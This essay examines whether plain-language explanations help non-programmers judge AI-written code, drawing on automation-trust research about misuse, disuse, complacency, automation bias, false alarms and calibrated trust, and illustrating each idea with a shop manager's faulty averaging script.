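# Misuse and disuse of automation: do explanations help non-experts rely on AI-written code only when they should?

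## Who checks AI-written code, and what an explanation of it is

AI coding tools turn a request in ordinary language into a computer program. The overseer is the person who then decides whether to use the program, ask for changes or throw it away. Until recently, overseers were nearly always programmers who could read the code, but many today cannot. A non-expert overseer is someone who could not have written the code and cannot reliably judge it by reading it. They rely on whatever else the tool supplies, usually a few sentences in plain language about what the code does.

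Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise machines such as autopilots and alarms. They distinguish misuse (relying on automation more than its performance warrants) from disuse (neglecting automation that deserves to be used). People who oversee AI-written code can make either mistake. A good explanation of the code would help them avoid both, but a poor one might only make them more comfortable.

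### The people who approve the code

AI now drafts a large share of new software. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, programmers propose changes to a project through pull requests, which somebody reviews before the project accepts them. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that AI agents, which write and run code over many steps with little supervision, drafted more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These figures include only the agents GitHub can detect, and they measure the share of pull requests, not of lines of code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build AI models, each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

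Professional programmers can read AI-written code, though some have largely stopped. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam could still read the code if something seemed off, which a non-expert overseer can't do.

The number of such overseers is hard to estimate, but it is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, has more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% of them are knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group is growing more than three times as fast as the developers. Many of these people want a report or a spreadsheet, not software, but the AI tool often writes code to produce it. To analyse a table of sales figures, for example, it will often write a short program and run it out of the user's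 sight. Virk and Liu found in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) that 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals used AI tools to analyse data daily or weekly.

Other people set out to build software by prompting alone. In "vibe coding", the user describes what the program should do, runs the code the AI returns, and describes what is wrong with it until it seems to work. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a student of educational management in Bucharest, with no background in software, who built an app for organising school trips this way. The tool made significant mistakes, and she had to test the app and get its bugs corrected before she could use it.

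In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split evenly between non-developers, novices and professionals. The groups did not differ detectably in how they rated the quality of AI-written code, so the non-developers were not naive about its flaws. But about 45% of the professionals said that they always check the code before using it, while the only people who said they never check were non-developers. Non-developers were also the most likely to give up on fixing a problem because they could not understand the code. Coding practice may matter more than being a "non-developer". Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much each person used AI tools and how much they coded without them, the amount of independent coding predicted checking, but group membership no longer did. These results are self-reported, and people may well overstate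 how often they check.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and shows a fairly clear division of labour between the person and the tool. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People in software occupations reached what Anthropic calls verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. A model judged success from the transcript, and it could count the user's own statement that the result was right as verifying evidence. A session could therefore count as a success despite a fault that nobody noticed, which matters when the user is not an expert.

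### Programs, tests and faults

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. Code is the text of those instructions, and a script is a short program that does a single job.

A shop manager asks an AI tool for the average monthly spending per customer. The shop has four customers, who spent 100, 60, 0 and 0 last month, so the answer is 160 divided by 4, or 40. The tool writes a script, but one line drops customers with no purchases before averaging, so the script divides 160 by 2 and returns 80. The tool explains beneath the number that the script "totals each customer's purchases and averages them". The explanation sounds right, and the manager has no reason to expect any particular figure.

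The line that drops customers is a fault, or bug, meaning a place where the code does something other than what the person wanted. If the manager had asked what a typical *buying* customer spends, 80 would be the correct answer and the same script would have no fault. So a skilled programmer who read the code without knowing the manager's purpose could not be certain that it was faulty, while the manager, who knows the purpose, cannot read the code. People who are not experts in code are often experts in the subject it deals with. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python, a common programming language, but who can state exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and can spot the unusual case that it gets wrong at the end of the month. The shop manager lacks any sign that a decision was made about the two non-buying customers. That decision was about how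 to do the job, and users mostly leave such decisions to the tool.

Running the script would not have given the sign, because it produces a reasonable-looking number and no error message. To test a program, somebody chooses an input, works out the right answer beforehand, and compares the program's answer with it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) sorted 527 researchers' accounts of using AI to write code. They found many phrases like "I tested the suggestion" and judged that these usually meant only that the person had run it. On that reading, 52.8% of the accounts described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. These were scientists who program, most of them at American universities, so there is little reason to expect more formal testing from a shop manager.

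A test can also miss an error if its input doesn't expose it. Suppose the tool tests its own script for calculating average spending on two customers who spent 100 and 60. The script returns the correct average, 80, and passes. Adding a third customer who spent nothing lowers the correct average to 53.33, but the same script still returns 80 and fails.

A silent defect is a fault in code that runs and passes the checks provided. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes wrong code that passed the checks, and sometimes wrong code that failed them, with a comment pointing to the problem. Participants could find a silent defect only by inspecting the code, reasoning about the requirements or devising their own tests. In one silent defect, which resembles the shop manager's, a billing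 program that was supposed to track a member's charges ignored refunds. Anybody can notice a failed check, but silent defects are difficult for non-experts, and an explanation might be the only warning they get.

### The four outcomes of a decision

The overseer either accepts or rejects an output, and the output is either correct or faulty. Sending it back for changes counts here as rejection.

| | The script is correct | The script is faulty |
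|---|---|---|
| **The overseer accepts it** | Right acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
| **The overseer rejects it or sends it back** | Wrong rejection | Right rejection |

A manager who accepts the figure of 80 and uses it to plan the year's budget has made a wrong acceptance. A wrong rejection could occur if the script were correct and returned 40. The manager might think of the regulars, who spend far more than that, and decide that 40 is too low. If the manager then tells the tool to fix the number, it may replace the correct script with an incorrect one.

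Wrongly rejecting code usually leads to another round of prompting, or an afternoon of doing the sums by hand. The harm from wrongly accepting it depends on what the output is for, and can be trivial or ruinous. Both errors are hard to learn from, because the manager can't tell from the screen afterwards whether the decision was right.

Both are also single events, while misuse and disuse are patterns. A sensible person using a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000 will occasionally accept a wrong output. If the stakes are low and checking takes a lot of work, that person has relied on the tool about as much as they should, so approving one bad script is not yet misuse.

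### Four things people call an explanation

An explanation, in the broad sense, is any text or display that describes to the overseer what an output does or why it is right. It need not show how the AI arrived at the output. There are at least four kinds of explanation, and they would give the shop manager very different chances of noticing the missing customers.

The most common kind of explanation describes what the code does, such as "Totals each customer's purchases and averages them." This description fits the faulty script about as well as a correct one because it doesn't specify which customers the script includes in the average, so a manager couldn't use it to tell the two apart. A fuller description, such as "leaves out customers with no purchases, totals the rest and averages them," would reveal the fault to anyone who knows what the average is for. A longer description wouldn't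 necessarily help, because a page about file formats and rounding could still omit which customers the script leaves out.

A justification gives reasons why the output is right. For example, the tool might add that dividing total spending by the number of customers is the standard way to compute an average per customer. This is true and supports the method the manager wanted, but it does not show whether the script follows that method, so a justification like this can be sound even when the number is wrong.

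Many AI systems also display reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers. In the manager's case, it might include "some customers have no purchases this month, so remove the empty rows first". That would be a clue if the manager read that far and understood how removing the rows changes an average. But displayed reasoning tends to be long and technical, and it may not be a complete or faithful record of what led the model to its output.

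Evidence, by contrast, shows what the program does and leaves the overseer to draw the conclusion. For example, the tool could print a small table showing four customers' spending (100, 60, 0 and 0) and the program's result, 80. The overseer can check this with arithmetic, without knowing how to program. But someone has to choose the sample, and if the tool picks two customers who both bought something, the table will be accurate but won't show how the program treats customers who bought nothing.

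Real explanations often mix these. Virk and Liu hid the code from business professionals and showed them short explanations that each described a procedure, gave reasons for parts of it and reported a result. An experiment that finds "explanations" helpful or harmful has therefore usually tested one particular mix, and the finding may not apply to others.

### Better judgement or readier acceptance

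An explanation like the manager's might make a person better at telling good scripts from bad ones, or only more willing to accept any script. These effects are easy to confuse, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a manager receives 100 scripts, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty. Without explanations, the manager is wary and accepts 60% of each kind, which is 48 correct scripts and 12 faulty ones. The manager also rejects 8 faulty scripts, so 56 of the 100 decisions are right.

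Now the tool begins to add explanations, and the manager accepts 90% of the correct scripts and 90% of the faulty ones. Right decisions rise to 74, made up of 72 right acceptances and 2 right rejections, but only because most of the scripts were correct. The manager is no better than before at telling the two sorts apart, since a faulty script is as likely to be accepted as a correct one, and wrong acceptances have risen from 12 to 18. If the explanations had improved the manager's judgement, the acceptance rates would have differed more, with the manager accepting, say, 72 of the correct scripts and only 4 of the faulty ones.

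## Misuse, disuse and abuse of automation

The shop manager who accepts 90% of correct scripts and 90% of faulty ones may be relying on the tool too much, though perhaps not if a faulty script does little harm. The usual terms for such cases come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of how people work with automated systems in fields such as aviation, manufacturing and medicine. Use, misuse and disuse there refer to what the person operating a system does, while abuse refers to what the people who designed it or put it in place do.

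### Parasuraman and Riley's account

Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk influence it, but these factors interact and people differ a great deal, so Parasuraman and Riley thought it hard to predict whether a given person would use a given system. According to *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a set of notes on their paper, people tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than their own skill at the task, and the effort of deciding whether to use an aid can put them off one that would have helped.

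Misuse, or overreliance, leads people to monitor the automation badly or to make biased decisions. Monitoring depends on how busy people are, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how clearly its displays show what it is doing. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mostly to false alarms.

Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for how it will affect people's performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. In one of the paper's cases, a transit system's policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a train collision.

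Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can also cause misuse and disuse. A designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator watching a machine that seldom fails, and people in that position tend to stop watching closely. If a designer sets an alarm to catch every conceivable danger without considering how many false alarms it will give, operators end up ignoring it. An investigator who looked only at the operator would see someone who trusted the machine too much or too little, and would miss the design decision that made this likely.

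### Misuse through complacency

Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that appears to be working. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

The classic laboratory demonstration is *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a desktop flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose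 routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that people over-relied on an automated routine both when it detected 87.5% of malfunctions and when it detected only 56.25%. This is surprising, because a routine that misses nearly half of all malfunctions should not be left unmonitored. People seem to have become complacent more because the routine's performance was consistent than because it was good. One proposed explanation is that everyone began with about the same trust in the routine, and only those who saw its performance fluctuate became more sceptical.

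Workload also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Most people who approve AI-written code are busier than that, since they asked for the code in order to get on with something else. The tool's explanations also tend to have the same confident style whether the code is right or wrong, so little on the surface varies. The comparison is limited, though, because participants in the simulator could have seen every failure by looking at the right part of the screen, whereas a non-expert overseer can look straight at a fault in the code and not recognise it.

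### Misuse through automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the automation did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it.

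Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

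Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, they averaged 83.03 correct responses and the unaided students 71.85. By subtraction, they averaged about 5.6 correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed, compared with 11.8 for the unaided students. Relying on the aid was therefore worthwhile if all events mattered equally, but not if the 12 failures were the events that could bring down the aircraft.

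The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its mistakes. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, while their average estimates were about 81% and 82%. Their reliance on the aid, a behaviour, did not match their trust in it, an attitude. Telling people that an AI tool can make mistakes may therefore do little to stop them accepting those mistakes.

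Unlike the students, who had gauges, the shop manager had only an explanation from the tool that had made the mistake. Accepting the figure of 80 was a wrong acceptance, but it does not fit the definition of a commission error very well, because the manager had no contrary evidence to neglect. The manager could have created some by working out the average for four customers by hand. It would be fair to call the acceptance automation bias if the manager had thought of doing this and didn't bother, but less fair if nobody had ever suggested that a script might need such a check.

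### What would have paid better

"Overreliance" implies a correct amount of reliance, which Dzindolet and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, define by its results. Relying on an aid is misuse when ignoring it would bring larger gains or smaller losses, and failing to rely on it is disuse when relying on it would bring the better result. On this reading, how much someone should rely on a system depends on the stakes and the person's alternatives as well as the system's reliability.

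Whether relying on an aid is misuse depends on the alternatives. For the students in Skitka's study, relying on the aid was misuse compared with using it and also glancing at the gauges, but not compared with ignoring it, since relying on it raised their scores. A non-expert overseeing AI-written code usually has worse alternatives than glancing at a gauge, such as testing the program on cases worked out by hand, paying a programmer to look at it, or doing without it. Accepting the tool's output can be better than any of these, even when the tool is mediocre.

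Dzindolet and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Before answering, they saw the verdict of an aid that was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students answered wrongly 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. The researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

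That conclusion is open to doubt by their own definition. Anyone who gives a good aid some weight will make more mistakes when it is wrong than when it is right, so the gap between 27% and 13% shows that the aid influenced people, but not that it influenced them too much. It is more worrying that the pattern was the same at every level of reliability. A sensible person would rely more on an aid that is 90% accurate than on one that is 60% accurate, which is only slightly better than chance.

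According to the framework, people decide whether to use an aid mainly by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. They also put in less effort when they feel dispensable, when other tasks compete for their attention, or when the work is dull. Non-expert overseers can't write code, so they will nearly always judge the tool to be better at it. The framework therefore predicts that they will rely heavily on almost any coding tool that seems to work. An explanation that sounds competent could increase their reliance further by making their own contribution feel unnecessary.

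Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, divide the mistakes behind misuse and disuse into failing to recognise that there is an alternative, misjudging how good the options are, and knowingly choosing the worse one. All three could happen in the shop. The manager might not realise that anyone can test a script without reading it, might overrate the tool, or might know that the number needs checking and send it off anyway because it is late on a Friday. An informative explanation can help with misjudgement, and perhaps with recognition if it mentions a choice that the manager hadn't noticed, but it won't do much when the manager knowingly skips the check.

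### Disuse and the arithmetic of false alarms

People also turn down help that would benefit them. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In other experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students judged the photographs before seeing the aid's verdict. They then chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen photographs, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. Low initial expectations of the aid don't explain this, because participants had predicted that an automated aid would make only about 14 errors in 200. Some said they trusted themselves more, and others felt that a reward should reflect their own work.

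This kind of disuse happens only when people have their own answer and prefer it. Non-expert overseers often have a view about the result, even though they seldom have one about the code. The manager who rejects a correct average of 40 because the regulars spend more than that makes much the same mistake as the students.

False alarms are another cause of disuse. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that when a dangerous condition is rare, most warnings of it will be false, even if the detector is very sensitive and warns only on strong evidence. Operators then respond slowly or not at all.

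A program that checks AI-written code for faults can also give mostly false warnings. Suppose that 5% of programs are faulty, and that the checker flags 90% of the faulty programs and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 50 are faulty and the checker flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct programs, so 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are true. In general, the share of warnings that are true is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of programs that are faulty, *d* is the share of faulty programs that the checker flags, and *f* is the share of correct programs that it flags.

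The result depends heavily on how common faults are. The table below shows results for the same checker, again for 1,000 programs, with only the quality of the programs changed.

| Share of programs that are faulty | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

As coding tools make fewer errors, a larger share of an unchanged checker's warnings are false. An overseer who found the warnings useful a year ago might now see eleven false ones for every true one and learn to ignore them.

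Whether clicking past the checker's warnings is disuse depends on how much worse a wrong acceptance is than a wrong rejection. At a fault rate of 5%, rejecting every flagged program prevents 45 wrong acceptances for every 95 wrong rejections it causes, so it is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrong rejection. At a fault rate of 1%, a wrong acceptance has to be more than 11 times as bad. Ignoring the checker may be reasonable for a script that sorts holiday photographs, but it almost certainly isn't for one that calculates wages.

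An overseer who stops paying attention to the checker also misses the evidence that a program is probably correct when the checker gives no warning. In the 5% case, 860 programs receive no warning, and only 5 of these (about 0.6%) are faulty. Accepting only unflagged programs is therefore much safer than accepting everything.

A programmer can often check whether a warning is real by looking at the flagged program. A non-expert overseer usually can't, and has to either act on every warning or ignore them all. The checker's setting therefore matters more for non-experts. If a stricter version flagged only 60% of faulty programs and 1% of correct ones, about 76% of its warnings would be true at the 5% fault rate, but it would miss 20 faulty programs in every 1,000 programs checked, instead of 5. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to designers who choose this trade-off without considering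 how rare the problem is. One remedy they discuss is an alarm that shows how likely the danger is, instead of only sounding or staying silent.

### Is the lay approver's role a case of abuse?

A company might give its sales staff a coding agent and make each of them the final approver of what it writes for them, even though they can't read the code and have only the agent's explanation to help them. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse if the company set it up without due regard for how well people can do the job.

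There is a strong case that it does meet the definition. The approver's role looks like a by-product, since the agent writes and explains the program and the human only has to approve it. The monitoring experiments give little reason to think that people will stay alert in such a role, and these people could not check the code even if they did. Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension meaningless. They propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research and halt its development if those people cannot explain it without an AI's help. The proposal is for the leading AI companies and would be absurd to impose on a sales department. But the sales staff would fail such an audit by definition, because it requires a thorough understanding of how the implementation behaves.

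Whoever clicks to accept AI-written code takes on responsibility for it, and checking it takes effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of reviewing code. Respondents did not reject AI-written contributions out of hand, but their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, testing beyond the routine automatic checks, and a human who would answer questions and maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when the rationale, the testing or the owner is missing. Respondents described what they would do, which may differ from what they do under pressure. Professional reviewers can defer a contribution or send it to somebody better placed to judge it, but the salesperson can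 neither do the missing work nor pass it on, so it stays undone until something goes wrong.

Somebody has to decide, though, and the salesperson knows the program's purpose better than a programmer would. Lay approval may also replace something worse, such as a spreadsheet full of errors that nobody checks. And many non-expert overseers chose the tool themselves, so no manager imposed it on them, although its designers still decided what the overseers would see before accepting its output.

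This reply is right about purpose but doesn't cover correctness. The salesperson is well qualified to judge whether the average should include every customer, but badly qualified to judge whether the script includes them. The company can give the salesperson a job they can do by asking only for the first judgement and leaving the second to tests or a programmer. If it treats one click as settling both, it has probably committed abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, unless the stakes are trivial or it has some evidence that its staff can catch faults from explanations. Their definition depends on due regard, which the company could show with an inexpensive trial using a few deliberately faulty scripts.

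Another option is to make the approver accountable, but with non-experts this would probably replace some misuse with disuse. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Mosier and colleagues that people who feel accountable for their decisions verify more and show less automation bias. This should work for people who have a means of checking, as Skitka's students did. Accountability gives non-experts a reason to try harder but no new way to check the code. They would probably become anxious and reject more programs, both correct and faulty.

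Requirements for a "human in the loop" often do not solve this problem. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and that 74% of these policies required human involvement. Such a rule is easy to satisfy with a person who understands nothing, unless it also specifies what the person must be able to do.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues summarise it as requiring a design that lets overseers understand the system's capabilities and limitations, and note that it does not specify well how much understanding is enough. The text adopted in 2024 also mentions automation bias by name, stating that overseers should be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Skitka's results suggest that awareness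 is a weak safeguard, because the students in that study knew that the aid made mistakes and even overestimated how many.

The requirement is not yet in force for the systems it mainly concerns. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. An ordinary sales script is in none of those categories, so Article 14 will not protect most non-expert overseers of code even then.

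### Unlucky and lucky overseers

An accountant asks a coding tool for a script that lists overdue invoices. The tool has handled such jobs well for months, and a mistake would only delay a reminder. The accountant checks five invoices by hand, including one due on the last day of a month, and accepts the script. It turns out to mishandle invoices due on 29 February.

In this instance, the accountant would have done better to ignore the tool. But the definition from Dzindolet and colleagues makes sense only if it refers to the results a person could reasonably have expected beforehand, over many decisions of the same kind. On that reading the accountant did nothing wrong, since a more thorough check would have been more trouble than a late reminder. If the definition applied to each decision in hindsight, any reliance on something that failed would count as misuse.

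A colleague of the accountant approves a script that calculates sales tax without testing it or reading the explanation. The script is correct, so this is a right acceptance, but it may still be part of a pattern of misuse. Suppose the tool gets 95% of such scripts right and each correct one saves an hour of work. Out of 20 scripts, 19 will save an hour each and one will be faulty, so accepting all 20 is better than not using the tool only if the faulty one takes less than 19 hours to fix. An error in a tax return could easily take longer than that, in which case approving every script unchecked is misuse, even though this one is correct.

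If the colleague did the same with scripts that tidy up a newsletter's mailing list, a fault might waste half an hour. Approving them all without reading them would then be about the right amount of reliance. Carelessness and misuse often go together, but a careless person can rely on a tool to the right degree by accident.

We can't tell which it is from the colleague's record. If 5% of scripts are faulty, there is a 60% chance that ten in a row will all be correct, and even if one is faulty, the defect could go unnoticed. A better test would be to give the colleague a tool known to be worse, or a job where mistakes are known to be serious, and see whether they approve scripts more slowly.

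## Calibrated trust and how to measure it

Giving the colleague a worse tool would test their reliance. Most researchers studying this problem start with trust, which comes before reliance, and ask whether people trust a system as much as it deserves. Lee and See set out the vocabulary for that question in 2004. Their best-known standard is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. An overseer's trust can be well calibrated even if they never catch a faulty script.

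### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Other researchers had used the word for an intention or for reliance itself. Lee and See instead describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

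Other things affect each step, including workload, the effort of using the system, lack of time and people's confidence in their own ability. A shop manager might trust a script but still redo the sum by hand because the owner insists on it, or distrust it but use its figure because a meeting starts in five minutes.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much attitude and behaviour can differ. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued either for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right and felt sure about.

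Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, these participants gave in 67% of the time if the assistant had been right until then and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the accurate assistant and 48% for the inaccurate one, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without feedback, participants' ratings of how deceptive the assistant was depended on which one they had talked to, so they had noticed something about it, but this did not change how much they relied on it.

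People who approve AI-written code are mostly in the position of the group without feedback, because silent defects stay hidden.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust is trust that falls short of that capability and can lead to disuse. Calibration concerns only the level of trust. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment.

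Suppose a coding tool correctly writes 95% of scripts that only sort and total figures, but 60% of scripts that involve dates. If an overseer asks for equal numbers of each, the tool is right 77.5% of the time. An overseer who expects 77.5% accuracy on both kinds has the average right but no resolution. One who expects 80% on the first kind and 75% on the second has a little resolution, but their trust differs by only 5 points when the tool's capability differs by 35.

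Functional specificity means that trust reflects what separate functions or modes can do, so a mistake with dates lowers trust in the tool's handling of dates but not in its totals. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the tool can do. If an update makes the tool worse at dates, an overseer whose trust has low temporal specificity will still trust it with dates weeks later as much as before the update.

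Experiments on process control suggest that people can, to a fair extent, judge parts of a system separately and adjust their trust over time. When one automatic controller developed a fault, operators trusted it less but did not lose trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Their trust took time to fall after a fault and to recover. An equation that included this delay accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

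Those operators could see that a controller had failed, and which one, but both are harder to see with coding tools. A single chat window handles dates, totals and everything else, so the screen doesn't show which functions the tool performs well and which it performs badly. Lee and See also describe a loop in which people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Silent defects do little to interrupt that loop, so after a year of approving scripts, an overseer may be more confident in the tool without knowing any more about how well it works.

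### What trust rests on and how it forms

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

The shop manager has some information about the tool's purpose, since its maker sells it for jobs like this one, but little about its performance, because nobody checked the earlier figures. The explanation, "totals each customer's purchases and averages them", is about process. People also infer one kind of information from another, so a manager who finds the described process sensible may conclude that the tool performs well. That inference is sound only if the script follows the description.

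People can process this information analytically, by weighing evidence about what the system is likely to do. They can also use analogy, placing the system in a category they already trust or relying on its reputation. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, and gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. People also respond emotionally, and Lee and See think emotion influences analysis more than the reverse. They also think careful calculation better describes how people should form trust than how they actually do.

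People who judge by feeling or analogy can be swayed by features unrelated to capability. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on its "real world feel", which included how fast it responded and whether it listed a street address. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures. Lee and See conclude that trust tends to rise when a display gives concrete details that are consistent and clearly organised, and AI tools produce text like that by default.

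A non-expert overseer can analyse a tool's track record, if there is one, but not the code it writes. They must therefore judge the code by analogy and feeling, or from an explanation that turns it into something they can analyse.

### What designers should show

Lee and See first advise designing for appropriate trust, not greater trust. The table lists their main suggestions about what to show or teach operators, with an invented example of what each might mean for the shop manager.

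| Advice from Lee and See | An example for the shop manager | What the manager needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Show past performance | "188 of the last 200 averages were right" | Only a sense of what the figure means |
| Show how past performance depends on the situation | The same record, split by whether some customers had bought nothing | Knowing which situation applies |
| Reveal intermediate results of the process | "4 customers loaded, 2 removed, 2 averaged" | Seeing why removing customers matters |
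| Simplify the algorithm | A short formula in place of a 40-line script | The ability to read the formula |
| Show the purpose and range of applications | "For draft reports, not for audited accounts" | Knowing what the figure is for |
| Train operators in the mechanisms behind the system's behaviour | A course on how scripts treat missing data | Enough programming to follow the course |

Simplifying the algorithm, teaching its mechanisms and revealing intermediate results all depend on the person being able to understand the process once they see it, although Lee and See do say that intermediate results must be comprehensible to the operators. It is easier to make results comprehensible to a pilot or a plant operator, who has usually trained for years in the process that the automation controls. The manager could use "2 removed" because it is about customers. A line about the script dropping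 null rows before aggregation would be useless to the manager, even though it describes the same step.

Performance records take much less effort to read, but somebody has to produce them. Before anyone can report that 188 of 200 averages were right, the tool's maker or the shop must work out the right answer for all 200. An overall record also shows the manager only how accurate the tool is on average. Splitting the record by situation is more useful because it could show that the manager should be careful this month in particular.

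Lee and See recognise that making automation perform better can make it harder for people to understand it well enough to trust it appropriately. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be the better choice. For a non-expert, a spreadsheet formula they can follow might be preferable to a cleverer script, provided the formula does the job.

### Chiou and Lee's revision

John Lee later revised this approach with Erin Chiou. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that the effort to calibrate trust neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation. They think designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to people and people can influence it. On this view, responsiveness and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than reliability and reliance in the design of advanced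 systems.

*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, which Chiou wrote with a different Lee, Jessica R. Lee, tries to make the idea measurable. Older research mostly assumed supervisory control, in which a person monitors a capable machine and the designer's task is to deliver the right information at the right time. Chiou and her co-author don't reject this approach, but they point out that people can have too much information and that hard decisions remain hard when everyone is well informed. They define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and give useful responses as situations vary. Their five working criteria are whether the machine has the resources for the task and signals when it doesn't, anticipates people's needs, makes the division of work clear, understands the context, and puts shared goals ahead of one person's local goals.

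Before writing the script, a responsive tool might have asked the shop manager whether to count customers who bought nothing. The manager could have answered at once, which would have prevented the fault. That is better than making the manager suspicious of the finished script, even if the suspicion is well calibrated.

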